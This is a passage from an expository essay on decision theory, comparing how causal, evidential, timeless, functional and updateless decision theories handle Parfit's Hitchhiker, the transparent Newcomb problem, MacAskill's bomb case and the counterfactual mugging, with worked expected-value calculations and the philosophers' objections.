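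Other philosophers have described similar cases. David Gauthier adapted one from David Hume about two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Both gain if they harvest together, but the farmer whose crop ripens first will have no selfish reason to return the help, so his neighbour never gives it. John Broome imagined a shepherd who would like to trade his juiciest lamb to a wolf for safe passage, but the wolf can tell that the shepherd will have no reason to hand over the lamb once the flock is safe.

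Parfit's stranger detects beliefs, Gauthier's farmer detects dispositions and Broome's wolf detects intentions. Greene argues that none of these abilities is essential. A traveller who believes that she will pay may change her mind in town, and a driver who expects this has no reason to rescue her. He might also rescue someone who believes that she will refuse, if he thinks she will change her mind and pay. The driver only needs to predict reliably what she will do, and reading her beliefs is one way to do that.

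### Why CDT and EDT agents refuse

Yudkowsky and Soares raise the payment to $1,000 and count death as a loss of $1,000,000. Their driver detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy.

If a CDT agent somehow reached town, she would keep her $1,000. Nothing she did there could put her back in the desert, so paying would gain her nothing.

An EDT agent also refuses to pay, but for a different reason. Once she is in town, she can see that she is safe, so her choice gives her no further evidence about the rescue. The probability that the driver rescued her is 1 whether she pays or refuses. Paying therefore scores −$1,000 and refusing scores 0.

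Neither agent is likely to reach town. At the roadside, each can work out that she would not pay once she got there, so if she promises to pay she is lying, and the driver will probably notice. Trying to feel sincere won't help her. In Yudkowsky's version, the driver also watches her face as he asks whether she has really thought the matter through, and whether she is trying to think one thing now while expecting to think another in the city.

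### The calculation at the roadside

A TDT agent's graph for this problem has a logical node for what her decision computation outputs when its input is "the driver has brought me to town". Arrows run from this node to what she does in town and to what she knows at the roadside about what she would do. That knowledge shows in her face, which influences the driver's forecast, and the forecast determines whether he takes her to town.

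The hitchhiker may never run the computation on that input, since the driver may leave her behind. The graph is the same either way, because the computation's output for that input doesn't depend on whether anyone runs it, and the driver is trying to predict that output.

The agent now sets the node to each of its possible values. The figure of 99 per cent does not by itself show how the driver's mistakes divide between honest and dishonest travellers, so assume that he misjudges 1 per cent of each. If the computation yields "pay", she has a 0.99 chance of getting a lift and losing $1,000, and a 0.01 chance of dying:

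0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

If it yields "refuse", she has a 0.99 chance of dying and a 0.01 chance of a free ride:

0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

Paying is better by $979,010. A CDT agent would gain the same amount by signing a binding contract before the driver looked at her, and would give up almost any smaller sum for the chance to do so.

An agent who pays does better in expectation than one who refuses if the driver's accuracy is above about 50.03 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares do not calculate this threshold, but it follows from their figures. If *p* is the driver's accuracy, an agent who pays expects −$1,000*p* − $1,000,000(1 − *p*), and an agent who refuses expects −$1,000,000*p*. The first value is higher when 1,999,000*p* is greater than 1,000,000.

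| Driver's accuracy | Agents who pay expect | Agents who refuse expect |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | −$10,990 | −$990,000 |
| 90% | −$100,900 | −$900,000 |
| 60% | −$400,600 | −$600,000 |
| 50% | −$500,500 | −$500,000 |

The threshold is a little lower than the 50.05 per cent in Newcomb's problem, because a traveller who is willing to pay gives up $1,000 only if the driver rescues her, whereas a one-boxer gives up $1,000 whatever is in the opaque box.

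A real driver might make one kind of mistake more often than the other. With these stakes, paying is the better policy whenever a refuser's chance of rescue is less than 99.9 per cent of a payer's. If a trusting driver rescues everyone who would pay and 95 per cent of those who would not, payers lose $1,000 each, while refusers face a 5 per cent chance of dying, which is equivalent to a loss of $50,000.

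### The calculation in town

At the roadside, even a CDT agent wants to be someone who will pay. The difficulty comes in town, where the traveller already knows that the driver rescued her. If she treats the rescue as fixed, she no longer weighs the large losses from being left behind, only the $1,000 she would pay the driver.

Yudkowsky gives TDT's rule for this situation in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*. Surgery on the agent's output leaves the output's causes unchanged, but the agent must take the facts that depend on the output, even those she has already observed, and "recompute what they would have been" if the output had been different.

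The rescue depends on what the hitchhiker's computation yields in town, because the driver decided by forecasting that result. When she supposes that it yields "refuse", she therefore imagines that the driver foresaw the refusal and probably left her in the desert, not that she is standing at the cash machine with $1,000 saved. Refusing still scores −$990,000 and paying −$10,990, as they did at the roadside, so she pays.

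This doesn't require her to doubt that she is in town. People often set aside a known fact when they ask what would have happened if something else had been different. In the discussion under his post, Yudkowsky uses the assassination of President Kennedy to distinguish two kinds of supposition. If a reliable source told us that Lee Harvey Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, we would conclude that someone else did. But if we ask what would have happened if Oswald had not fired, the usual answer is that nobody would have shot Kennedy, even though we know that he was shot. TDT is unusual in using the second kind of supposition to set aside a fact that comes before the choice.

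The agent reaches her answer in one step, without asking what kind of person she would like to be or relying on an earlier promise. According to Yudkowsky, she would pay even if she had not known at the roadside that the driver was predicting her, provided that he could credibly show he had done so with reasonable accuracy. If he had rescued her on the toss of a coin, the rescue would not depend on her output, so she would treat it as fixed and keep her money. The driver may not need to study her face, since the calculation is simple enough that he could predict her just from knowing that she follows TDT.

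A UDT agent also pays, but she does not need to recalculate the rescue. The best policy includes paying the driver in town, and seeing the town does not change which policy is best. Yudkowsky draws this contrast, writing that a TDT agent pays "even without the updateless feature".

The two methods give the same answer here because the fact that the TDT agent has observed depends on her own output. She treats observed facts that don't depend on her output, such as how a coin landed, as settled. In his July 2009 post, Yudkowsky therefore counted Parfit's Hitchhiker as a problem TDT could handle, but he had no general answer to the counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor asks for money after a coin toss has gone against the agent.

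### Does TDT as defined really pay?

Some critics deny that a TDT agent would pay, because she updates on her observations before she calculates and so assigns probability 1 to being in town. She remains certain of this even when she supposes that she refuses. On their view, paying only costs her $1,000, so she should refuse for the same reason as an EDT agent.

This objection is strongest when the driver is fallible. If he never made mistakes, "I am in town and I will refuse" would contradict the description of the problem, and it would be unclear how to calculate anything from that statement. But a driver who is right 99 per cent of the time sometimes rescues people who refuse. The traveller can consistently suppose that she will refuse and that he misjudged her, in which case she loses nothing by refusing.

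*Operationalizing FDT* traces the disagreement to an ambiguity in counterfactual surgery. The post is about FDT, but the ambiguity also affects TDT, because TDT agents perform surgery on a logical node too. After cutting the arrows into the node, an agent can either set its value and keep everything she has observed, or forget what she has observed about everything downstream of the node before setting its value.

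A CDT agent never has to choose between these definitions. The effects of her act are still in the future when she chooses, so she has observed none of them and has nothing to forget. But a logical node can have effects in the past, and the traveller has already observed one of them, the rescue.

The post also asks what would happen if the agent did not cut the incoming arrows at all, which gives four possible procedures.

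| | Keeps what she has observed downstream | Forgets what she has observed downstream |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the incoming arrows | Refuses | Pays |
| Leaves the incoming arrows | Refuses (this is EDT) | Pays |

Cutting the arrows makes no difference in this problem. The traveller pays if she forgets the rescue and refuses if she remembers it. The critics are therefore right about one way of defining the surgery, which may or may not be the one TDT uses.

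The formula that Yudkowsky published in August 2009 allows the traveller to pay after she has been rescued. In it the agent weighs each outcome by P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe), and "rest of universe" could easily include the rescue. But the rescue is then evidence about the whole conditional statement, and does not have to remain true under the supposition that she refuses. The traveller is asking how likely it is, given that the driver rescued her, that he would have left her behind if her computation had yielded "refuse". That probability can be high, just as it is probable, given that Kennedy died, that he would have lived if Oswald had not fired. The formula does not require her to pay, however, because it does not specify how to evaluate the boxed arrow (□→).

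Yudkowsky gives the missing instruction in his post discussing Drescher's proposal. The post contains both the formula and the rule about recalculating observed facts, and he applies the rule to Parfit's Hitchhiker by name.

Yudkowsky's 2010 paper does less to settle the dispute. He presents the hitchhiker as an argument against CDT before introducing TDT. When he later describes the timeless procedure, the agent returns whichever output gives the universe the highest expected utility "conditional upon" her computation returning it. Those words fit either definition of surgery. The paper doesn't include a formal algorithm, which would have had to adopt one of the two definitions.

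The formula for FDT is clearer because the observation x appears only as an input to the function. The traveller asks what would follow if her function returned "refuse" on the input "I am in town", without separately conditioning on being in town. As long as the probabilities P are not already conditioned on the rescue, the formula does not hold the rescue fixed.

The theory that Yudkowsky described in 2009 therefore does recommend paying, contrary to the critics' reading. But the critics are right that he did not derive this answer from a complete definition of TDT. He relied on a rule that he stated in a sentence of prose, and someone who doubts that the traveller should pay can reasonably ask why they should accept the rule. *Operationalizing FDT* allows for such a reader, who might hold that the traveller should pay only if she has made a commitment or adopted an updateless theory. The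 post also treats it as an open problem how an agent can forget a fact without forgetting how it is connected to other facts.

The rule also leaves it unclear how much the traveller should forget. Her presence in town is evidence about whether the driver made a mistake. Suppose that she was 99 per cent sure at the roadside that she would refuse to pay. Once she is in town, either the driver judged her correctly and she was wrong about herself, or she was right about herself and he made one of his rare mistakes. Each possibility began with a probability of 0.01 × 0.99, so they are now equally likely. If she recalculates the probability of rescue but keeps this new estimate of the driver, she will treat him as only 50 per cent accurate. Refusing then has an expected value of −$500,000 and paying −$500,500, so she refuses. If she also forgets what the rescue revealed about the driver, she goes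 back to treating him as 99 per cent accurate and pays. TDT agents need to forget this as well if they are to pay regardless of what they previously believed about themselves.

### Decision-contamination

Parfit's Hitchhiker is a decision-determined problem if the driver is an ideal predictor, who responds only to what the traveller would decide. It is not decision-determined in real life, because the driver has to predict her decision from her face and voice.

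Two travellers who would both pay can have different chances of rescue because one blushes more readily. Yudkowsky suggests that how easily someone blushes may depend on how she reasons. A traveller can also be wrong about what she will do. If she sincerely believes she will pay, the driver detects no lie and takes her to town. If she then changes her mind and keeps her $1,000, she does better than the traveller who pays, and far better than one who knew she would refuse. Her payoff depends on both her decision and what she believed it would be.

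Gloria, the agent who picks the best row from a table of decisions and payoffs, cannot use her method here, because two people who make the same decision may get different results. Yudkowsky imagines her shrugging and saying "not applicable". Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by assuming that their agents are clever enough to know what they would do in town, so a driver who can tell whether they are lying when they promise to pay can also tell whether they would refuse.

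Yudkowsky argues that if travellers could make themselves wrongly believe that they would pay, a wise driver would ignore their beliefs about their future actions and find another way of predicting them. Greene's argument supports the same conclusion, since the driver cares about beliefs only as a guide to what people will do. Self-deception would then fail as a general strategy, although a traveller who was honestly mistaken could still get a free ride from a driver who relied on her sincerity.

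The real-life problem isn't action-determined either. To be so, the driver would have to respond only to things the traveller had already done, and the traveller would need complete control over her expression and voice. Most people lack that control, and their faces reveal something about the decisions they expect to make. Yudkowsky therefore says that the problem has "decision-contamination", meaning that the payoff depends on both the decision and other facts about the person.

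He argues that any amount of contamination makes CDT the wrong way to calculate. If the driver's treatment of a traveller depends on her decision to a degree of only 0.0001, a CDT agent ignores that dependence, and her expected utilities are wrong by a corresponding amount. He is right about the calculation, but a small error will often leave the choice unchanged. For example, a driver might rescue about half of all travellers and be 0.0001 more likely to rescue those who would pay. If a traveller values her life at $1,000,000, the extra chance is worth $100 to her. Being willing to pay $1,000 costs her about $500 on average, because the driver rescues her and collects only about half the time. A TDT agent would therefore keep her money, as a CDT agent would. If the driver asked for $100 instead, the average cost would fall to about $50, and the TDT agent would pay while the CDT agent still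 refused.

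## The transparent Newcomb problem and acts that look irrational

In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent sees before choosing that one box holds $1,000 and the other $1,000,000. She may take both boxes or only the million. The predictor put the million there because he expected her to leave the thousand if she saw both boxes full. A TDT agent takes only the million, while CDT and EDT agents take both boxes.

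Leaving the $1,000 looks like a plain mistake in the transparent Newcomb problem. In the original problem, a one-boxer gives up $1,000 without knowing whether the opaque box is full. In the transparent version, the million is hers whatever she does next, and she can take the thousand too. Yudkowsky and Soares, who take the case from Drescher's *Good and Real*, accept that the most common view favours taking both boxes. But they recommend leaving the thousand, and they compare this with paying the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker, which many people find reasonable.

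### Two full boxes and a lift out of the desert

In each story, someone provides a benefit worth $1,000,000 if he expects the agent to give up $1,000 after receiving it. The table shows what the agent ends up with, counting death in the desert as a loss of $1,000,000.

| | Two visible boxes | Parfit's Hitchhiker |
|---|---|---|
| He provides the benefit and she gives up $1,000 | $1,000,000 | −$1,000 |
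| He provides the benefit and she keeps the $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $0 |
| He does not provide the benefit | $1,000 | −$1,000,000 |

Every figure for the boxes is $1,001,000 higher than the matching figure for the desert. Adding the same sum to every outcome cannot change which choice is better, so an agent who cares only about these amounts should treat the two problems alike.

Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time about both kinds of agent. An agent who would leave the thousand expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. An agent who would take it expects 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. The difference is $979,010, which is also what the traveller gains by being someone who pays. A TDT agent reaches her answer the same way as in the hitchhiker's case. The million depends on what her computation yields when she sees two full boxes, so if she supposes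 it yields "take both", she recalculates the contents of the box and finds it probably empty. Any doubts about that rule in the hitchhiker's case apply here too.

The problem changes depending on exactly what the predictor forecasts. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, he predicts what the agent would do on seeing two full boxes, so she loses nothing by taking the thousand if she finds the larger box empty. In Schwarz's version, he predicts what she will actually do. If she would leave the thousand when the larger box is full and take it when the box is empty, this predictor will be right whether or not he fills the box, so the story doesn't determine which he does. Schwarz takes FDT to recommend leaving the thousand in his version even when the larger box is visibly empty, so the agent gets nothing.

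Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people who would pay the driver still take both boxes because they vividly picture the death in the desert in one story and the abandoned cash in the other. Refusing to pay the driver also means betraying someone who saved your life, whereas nobody owes a predictor anything. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions that depend so much on how a story is told deserve little trust. They are right that the two cases should be decided the same way, but a reader could equally decide that a purely selfish traveller has no reason to pay.

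### Gibbard and Harper's millionaires

Gibbard and Harper described a version of the problem in 1978 and used it against one-boxers. In the passage that Yudkowsky quotes, each subject opens the opaque box first and then decides whether to take the $1,000 as well. Out of a million subjects, 10,000 have found a million dollars, and only 100 of those took the $1,000. The others explain that if they were the sort of person who took it, they would not be millionaires.

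Gibbard and Harper are responding to the taunt "If you're so smart, why ain't you rich?", which one-boxers address to two-boxers. They argue that if the taunt is a good argument when the box is opaque, it is equally good when it is transparent, since the people who leave the thousand are again the rich ones. But then it implies that someone who already has a million should refuse another thousand because people who refuse it tend to be millionaires. Gibbard and Harper find this absurd and conclude that the taunt was a bad argument in the opaque case too. EDT doesn't support one-boxing in the transparent case, because under both EDT and CDT the new millionaires should take the thousand.

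Yudkowsky accepts that the two cases go together but draws the opposite conclusion. He says nobody points to a bad result for the people who leave the thousand, since they are rich. In his view, the choice seems absurd because it is being judged by someone who already reasons as Gibbard and Harper do. If people tested each new theory by comparing each of its choices with those of their present theory, they could never change their minds. He proposes that they instead use their present picture of the world to work out what the followers of each theory receive, and compare the results.

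He illustrates the point with Abby, who has a mental fault: whenever she has exactly four options, she takes the one that comes first in the alphabet, and any other choice feels absurd to her. Offered a 50 per cent chance of $1,000, a 90 per cent chance of $10,000 or an 8 per cent chance of $100, she picks the 90 per cent chance, which is worth $9,000 on average. If she is also offered a 10 per cent chance of $10, she switches to the 8 per cent chance, worth $8 on average, because "eight" comes first alphabetically. Abby can discover the fault by noticing that people without it do better, even though her own choice still feels right.

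Abby's case shows that a feeling of absurdity can mislead, but not that Gibbard and Harper's feeling does. Abby picks the $8 gamble when a better one is available, so she would gain by switching. The millionaire who leaves the thousand gets nothing better in return. She would have more money if she took it, which is the act Yudkowsky rejects.

Yudkowsky also considers a version with higher stakes, in which a black hole is heading for Earth. The opaque box is either empty or holds a device with a 99 per cent chance of deflecting it, and the visible box holds a device with a 5 per cent chance. Many people would then beg the chooser to be someone who takes only the opaque box. But suppose the opaque box is made transparent and everyone can see the better device inside. If the two devices work independently, taking both raises the chance of survival from 99 to 99.05 per cent, and it is hard to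 imagine the people of Earth asking her to leave one behind.

### Three arguments for leaving the thousand

Yudkowsky and Soares offer three arguments of their own, from precommitment, from the value of information and from utility.

All parties to the argument from precommitment accept that CDT and EDT agents would both bind themselves to leave the thousand if they heard about the game in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares add that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave, predictably, as though one had. A CDT defender rejects this premise because only the binding comes early enough to influence the prediction. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Simon Burgess and James Joyce both accept the consequence that a rational agent's later acts can conflict with its plans.

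Yudkowsky and Soares reply that binding oneself takes foresight and often requires giving something up, so an agent who needs no contract is better off. That is true, but it gives someone who already sees the million no reason to leave the thousand. They also say that a theory is a weak candidate for the correct theory of rational choice if it recommends that its followers stop using it in future problems. This objection is harder to answer because the recommendation comes from CDT itself, so a defender of CDT has to say that a correct theory can recommend its own replacement.

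The argument from the value of information relies on the principle, familiar from economics, that a fully rational agent never expects to be worse off for learning something. EDT agents violate this principle. An EDT agent who cannot see whether the million is there takes one box and expects $990,000 from a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time. If she can see, she takes both boxes and expects $11,000. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold, provided the predictor took it into account, whereas an FDT agent would pay nothing.

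CDT agents would also pay nothing, because they take both boxes whether or not they can see inside. A CDT defender can therefore accept the principle and deny that the example counts against CDT. She could also reject the principle as a general rule. The EDT agent loses money because someone else predicted what she would do after looking, not because of the looking itself. A card player can lose in the same way when her opponents know that she has seen their hands.

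Yudkowsky and Soares think the argument from utility gives the other two arguments their force. FDT agents almost always find the box full, while CDT and EDT agents almost always find it empty. Anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, since she would get more of what she wants. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be strange if the correct theory were one that parents had to hide from their children.

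William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, answers that which theory a parent should want a child to follow depends on the world the child lives in and on what the parent knows. Suppose long-dead predictors had filled boxes for his daughter. If he did not know what was inside, he would want her to follow EDT or FDT, but if he did know, he would want her to follow CDT, because she would then get the extra thousand. The CDT defender thus rejects the premise that the best theory to have followed all along determines which act is rational now.

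### Does the predictor reward irrationality?

A CDT defender still has to explain why rational people end up poorer. Gibbard and Harper answer that a good predictor who pays for irrationality will make irrational people rich. David Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, prefers to say that irrationality is "richly pre-rewarded", because nobody should think that the irrational act causes the payment. He says the two-boxers never had the option of taking a million, because the predictor had reserved the money for irrational people.

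A predictor could reward an irrational way of choosing, for example by paying only people who choose by alphabetical order. Their winnings would not make the method rational. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that everyone has independent grounds for thinking alphabetical choice foolish. To dismiss a new theory in the same way, a critic must first show that leaving the thousand is irrational, which is the matter in dispute.

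Yudkowsky and Soares therefore restrict their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. They know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory, but they admit they cannot define fairness exactly. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, and a CDT agent may win. This seems unfair to the FDT agent, even though the punisher looks only at what people do. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for constructing an equivalent game against CDT agents to compare the two.

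Schwarz objects that defenders of CDT can use the word "fair" too. They will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the outcome depends partly on what is in the box, which the agent cannot control. MacAskill adds that, in the classic cases, each theory gets the most expected utility by its own definition of the term. These replies seem right, and they apply to both sides. Those who call the problem fair assume that the forecast is in some sense up to the agent, while those who say it rewards irrationality assume that leaving the thousand is irrational.

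FDT agents would take both boxes against some predictors. MacAskill imagines that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box, and that a predictor goes by nationality. This predictor does better than chance without representing anyone's reasoning, so an FDT agent would treat the link between his forecast and her choice as a mere correlation. MacAskill thinks that most possible predictors are more like this one than like a simulator, so FDT gives up one-boxing in most versions of the problem it was meant to solve. A defender can accept this result, because a CDT agent would not pay to bind herself to one-boxing against this predictor, since no promise would change where she was born. Whether a CDT agent would pay to precommit was the test that separated Newcomb's problem from the smoking case.

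### Parfit and Gauthier on rational irrationality

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, defends his view that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. On this view, neither the traveller nor the player needs a new theory of rational choice. The ordinary self-interest theory already implies that each should acquire the disposition if she can, but not that everything she does as a result is rational.

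Gauthier thinks the praise should carry over. He recommends constrained maximization, a theory that applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Gauthier thinks someone who has made a mutually beneficial agreement in such a game should keep it, and in other situations should pursue her own utility. As Darwall (2022) explains, Gauthier claims that this theory is correct, not just that people gain by believing it.

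Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, supports the view with a story about two farmers who could help each other harvest. The farmer whose crop ripens first will retire to Florida before he could suffer for failing to return the help, so only a sincere assurance will persuade his neighbour. But a rational farmer cannot sincerely assure anyone that he will do something he believes he will have sufficient reason not to do. If his reasons for each act come only from that act's consequences, he harvests alone. Gauthier concludes that such a farmer has misunderstood his reasons, and that he should return the help because doing so is part of the best overall course of action open to him. Giving a sincere assurance and then breaking it would leave him even better off, but nobody can choose that course, because giving a sincere assurance requires intending to keep it.

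This is a difficulty for Parfit because it suggests that a clear-headed person cannot adopt a useful disposition while believing that the acts it leads to are irrational. Parfit replies that she might manage it by indirect means such as hypnosis. And if she did have to believe Gauthier's theory to benefit, that would make the belief useful without making it true. Gauthier's original argument began from the self-interest theory and noted that, on that theory, people should adopt Gauthier's theory instead. Parfit credits Shelly Kagan with an objection to this argument. If the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's conflicting theory is false. If the self-interest theory is false, its implications about what people should believe do not matter.

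Gauthier's farmer is more like the hitchhiker than like the player who sees two full boxes. The farmer and the hitchhiker each give an assurance and must then decide whether to honour it. The player may never have heard of the predictor until she sees the money, in which case she has no earlier promise or plan to carry out.

Parfit relies mainly on an example. A man and a woman live on a desert island and can read each other's intentions. He tries to enslave her by threatening to set off a bomb. She makes herself into someone who ignores threats, with good reason to expect that this will keep her free. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both up unless she hands over a coconut. The question is whether it is rational for her to refuse and die.

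Gauthier at first said yes and later revised his principle. Parfit argues that the revision does not go far enough and suggests a further one. The table shows how the three versions apply to his island and to the boxes.

| It is rational to act on a disposition if the agent has reason to believe that … | The coconut | Two full boxes |
|---|---|---|
| acquiring it would make her life better, judged when she acquired it | Refuse and die | Leave the thousand |
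| acquiring it did make her life better | Hand it over, unless the disposition once saved her life | Leave the thousand |
| having it is making her life better now | Hand it over | Take the thousand |

Parfit rejects the middle version, Gauthier's revision, because it can still require her to die for the sake of a past benefit. The last version avoids this, but it no longer supports Gauthier's conclusion. Being trustworthy helps people while they negotiate but often stops helping once they have what they wanted. The player with two full boxes is in that position, since her disposition has already earned her the million and can now only cost her money.

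In another of Parfit's examples, a man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that a robber will see no point in threatening his children. The drug works, but under its influence he burns his own manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. On Gauthier's view, burning them is rational because it comes from a disposition that benefits him. TDT does not imply this. The robber responds to the drug, not to what happens to the manuscripts, so if the man could still calculate, he would find that burning them gained him nothing. A TDT agent judges her output in each situation by what depends on that output, so she can reject an act even if it comes from a useful disposition.

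### Schwarz's review

Schwarz thinks FDT closely resembles Gauthier's proposal and Justin Fisher's "Disposition-Based Decision Theory", and he faults Yudkowsky and Soares for mentioning neither. He calls FDT's advice in the transparent problem "insane", but concedes that this is not much of an objection, because neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

Schwarz puts more weight on how to measure success. If a CDT agent and an FDT agent face the same two full boxes, the CDT agent leaves with $1,000 more. The FDT agent does better only if the comparison includes which boxes each agent is likely to face. Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime should take this into account. But he prefers to compare how well the theories do in many different problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them, though he admits he can't prove that this test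 is better. The engineer could also build a CDT agent who cares about other people. Such an agent would cooperate in many of the situations where selfish CDT agents do badly. She would still take both visible boxes, but Schwarz thinks such problems practically never arise.

He also argues that FDT agents ask what would follow if FDT itself recommended an act, including how that would affect the choices of other people who may follow FDT. In his example, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore tells him to have children, while a CDT agent in his place would stay childless and happy.

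A defender could answer that if the father had also followed CDT, the happy son would not exist. The reply has some force, but it rests on a comparison of whole families, and the son was asking what to do with his own life. The example also shows that "fair" is unclear, because it is hard to say whether the son's existence depends on his own behaviour or on his father's. Schwarz thinks the agent could simply suppose that she is the kind of agent who makes a certain choice. People of either kind could exist, so she would not have to imagine a mathematical function giving a different output from the one it actually gives. For the two boxes, this would yield the same advice as FDT, and the son would not have to consider his father's choice when making his own.

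### The bomb in the left-hand box

In MacAskill's best-known objection, an agent who follows FDT dies as a result. She must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her to predict her choice. He put the bomb in the left-hand box if he expected her to take the right-hand one, and otherwise put nothing in it. He errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. He left a note saying that he expected her to take the right-hand box. She is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

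CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. According to MacAskill, an FDT agent takes the bomb, because if her function returned "left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned "left" too, so there would be no bomb and she would save $100. A TDT agent also takes the bomb if she recalculates the forecast, as she does with the two full boxes.

An agent who would take the right-hand box always loses $100, while one who would take the left-hand box loses nothing except in one case in 10²⁴, when she burns to death. The second policy is better on average unless burning to death is at least as bad as losing $10²⁶. This result depends heavily on the predictor being nearly perfect. If the agent counts her death as a loss of $10 million, she should take the left-hand box only if he errs less than once in 100,000 cases. In real life, seeing the bomb would give someone inclined to take that box an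 excellent reason to doubt his record.

MacAskill assumes there is no such doubt and proposes a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: when an agent is certain of her situation and of what each act will bring her, she should choose the act that brings her the most. Under this principle, the player should also take both visible boxes and the traveller should keep her money, so a TDT agent cannot accept it.

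In a comment on MacAskill's critique, Abram Demski defended updateless theories. He argues that a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it. The predictor's failure rate implies that things could have turned out otherwise, so we can judge policies by the probabilities that held before the agent saw the bomb. By that standard, taking the left-hand box is optimal, because if a trillion trillion agents with that policy went through the process, about one would burn and each of the others would save $100.

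MacAskill had already objected to this standard. In his example, someone expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tastes both and finds that she prefers hummus. He says that, judged by her earlier probabilities, she should order avocado. Demski answers that the best policy by those same probabilities is "order whichever I turn out to like", which gives her hummus. This answer works for the sandwiches because what she likes does not depend on what she would order. But the woman facing the bomb may still ask why savings made by agents in other possible situations should matter to her.

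Another commenter found the story ambiguous about what the simulated agent saw. If she saw an empty left-hand box, she would take it. The real agent, seeing a bomb, then knows that the predictor has erred, and updateless theories agree that she should pay the $100. The conflict arises only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) restates the case so that the predictor forecast what she would do on seeing a bomb in the left-hand box, and FDT still recommends taking that box. The commenter thinks that the objection then succeeds for humans, though not for artificial agents. Many people care about themselves in a way they do not care about their copies, and an updateless agent cannot make that distinction.

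*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) replies to MacAskill's objections, starting with the bomb. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) assumes that the agent and the predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure, and concludes that one-boxing must be the answer to Newcomb's problem. But a critic can accept that the prediction depended on the agent's procedure and still ask why this should matter to an agent who can see that the prediction was wrong.

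Gauthier's revised principle gives a different answer from FDT here. The woman can see that her disposition to take the left-hand box has not made her life better, so she need not act on it, whereas the player can see that her own disposition has made her rich. Someone following the principle could therefore leave the thousand and refuse the bomb. But a predictor who foresaw this would expect the woman to take the right-hand box on seeing a bomb, and would put one in the left-hand box.

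### What to evaluate

MacAskill suggests using CDT to assess separately everything that can be better or worse, including acts, characters and rules. It may then be right to become someone who pays drivers even if paying one is wrong. On this view, FDT can guide what sort of agent to be without competing with CDT as a test of acts. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this division because their agents choose by considering what would follow from the output of the function they are computing. These agents do not first acquire a character and then regret what it makes them do.

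The two sides can agree on every fact and probability and still disagree about what makes an act rational. CDT's defenders judge the act by its outcome given everything the player knows, and taking the thousand leaves her $1,000 richer. Yudkowsky and Soares judge it by how the player's disposition performs across the situations that a 99 per cent accurate predictor might put her in. By that standard, the disposition to leave the thousand is worth $979,010 more on average than the disposition to take it.

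## The counterfactual mugging

Parfit's hitchhiker pays for a lift she has already had. In the counterfactual mugging, a predictor asks the agent to pay for a prize she knows she will not get. A TDT agent refuses, at least as Yudkowsky first defined the theory, while a UDT agent pays.

### The coin and the two offers

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Vladimir Nesov (2009) describes a predictor called Omega, who tells the agent that he has just tossed a fair coin. It landed tails, so he is asking her for $100. If it had landed heads, he would have given her $10,000, but only if he predicted that she would pay the $100 after tails. She knows that he is honest and can predict whether she would pay even if he never asks. Paying or refusing has no other consequences for her.

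Yudkowsky discussed the problem that July using sums of $1,000 and $1,000,000. He made heads the losing side, but the table treats tails as the losing side in both versions.

| | After tails | After heads | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov's version: she would pay | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Nesov's version: she would refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Yudkowsky's version: she would pay | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $499,500 |
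| Yudkowsky's version: she would refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The averages for paying are 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950 and 0.5 × (−$1,000) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,500. Once she knows the coin landed tails, only the first column matters to her, and paying loses her $100 or $1,000.

Paying can be the better policy before the toss even if the predictor is imperfect. If he is equally accurate about people who would pay and people who would refuse, his accuracy only has to exceed 50.5 per cent in Nesov's version and 50.05 per cent in Yudkowsky's. The averages assume that every dollar is worth the same to her. Someone who would starve without her last $1,000 could reasonably turn down the gamble even before the toss.

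Nesov excludes several easy reasons for paying. The agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so she could not have signed a contract beforehand that would cost her $1,000 if she refused. She will never meet the predictor again. Nesov also supposes that the coin is deterministic, so even if there are many parallel worlds, it lands tails in nearly all of them.

Yudkowsky at first credited the problem to Drescher's *Good and Real*, then corrected himself. Drescher's book contains a related version of the transparent Newcomb problem, in which the predictor fills the larger box only if he expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind whether she sees that box full or empty. He is wrong one time in a hundred. An agent who always leaves the $1,000 usually profits, but when the predictor is wrong about her, she sees an empty box, still leaves the $1,000, and gets nothing.

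### Why a TDT agent refuses

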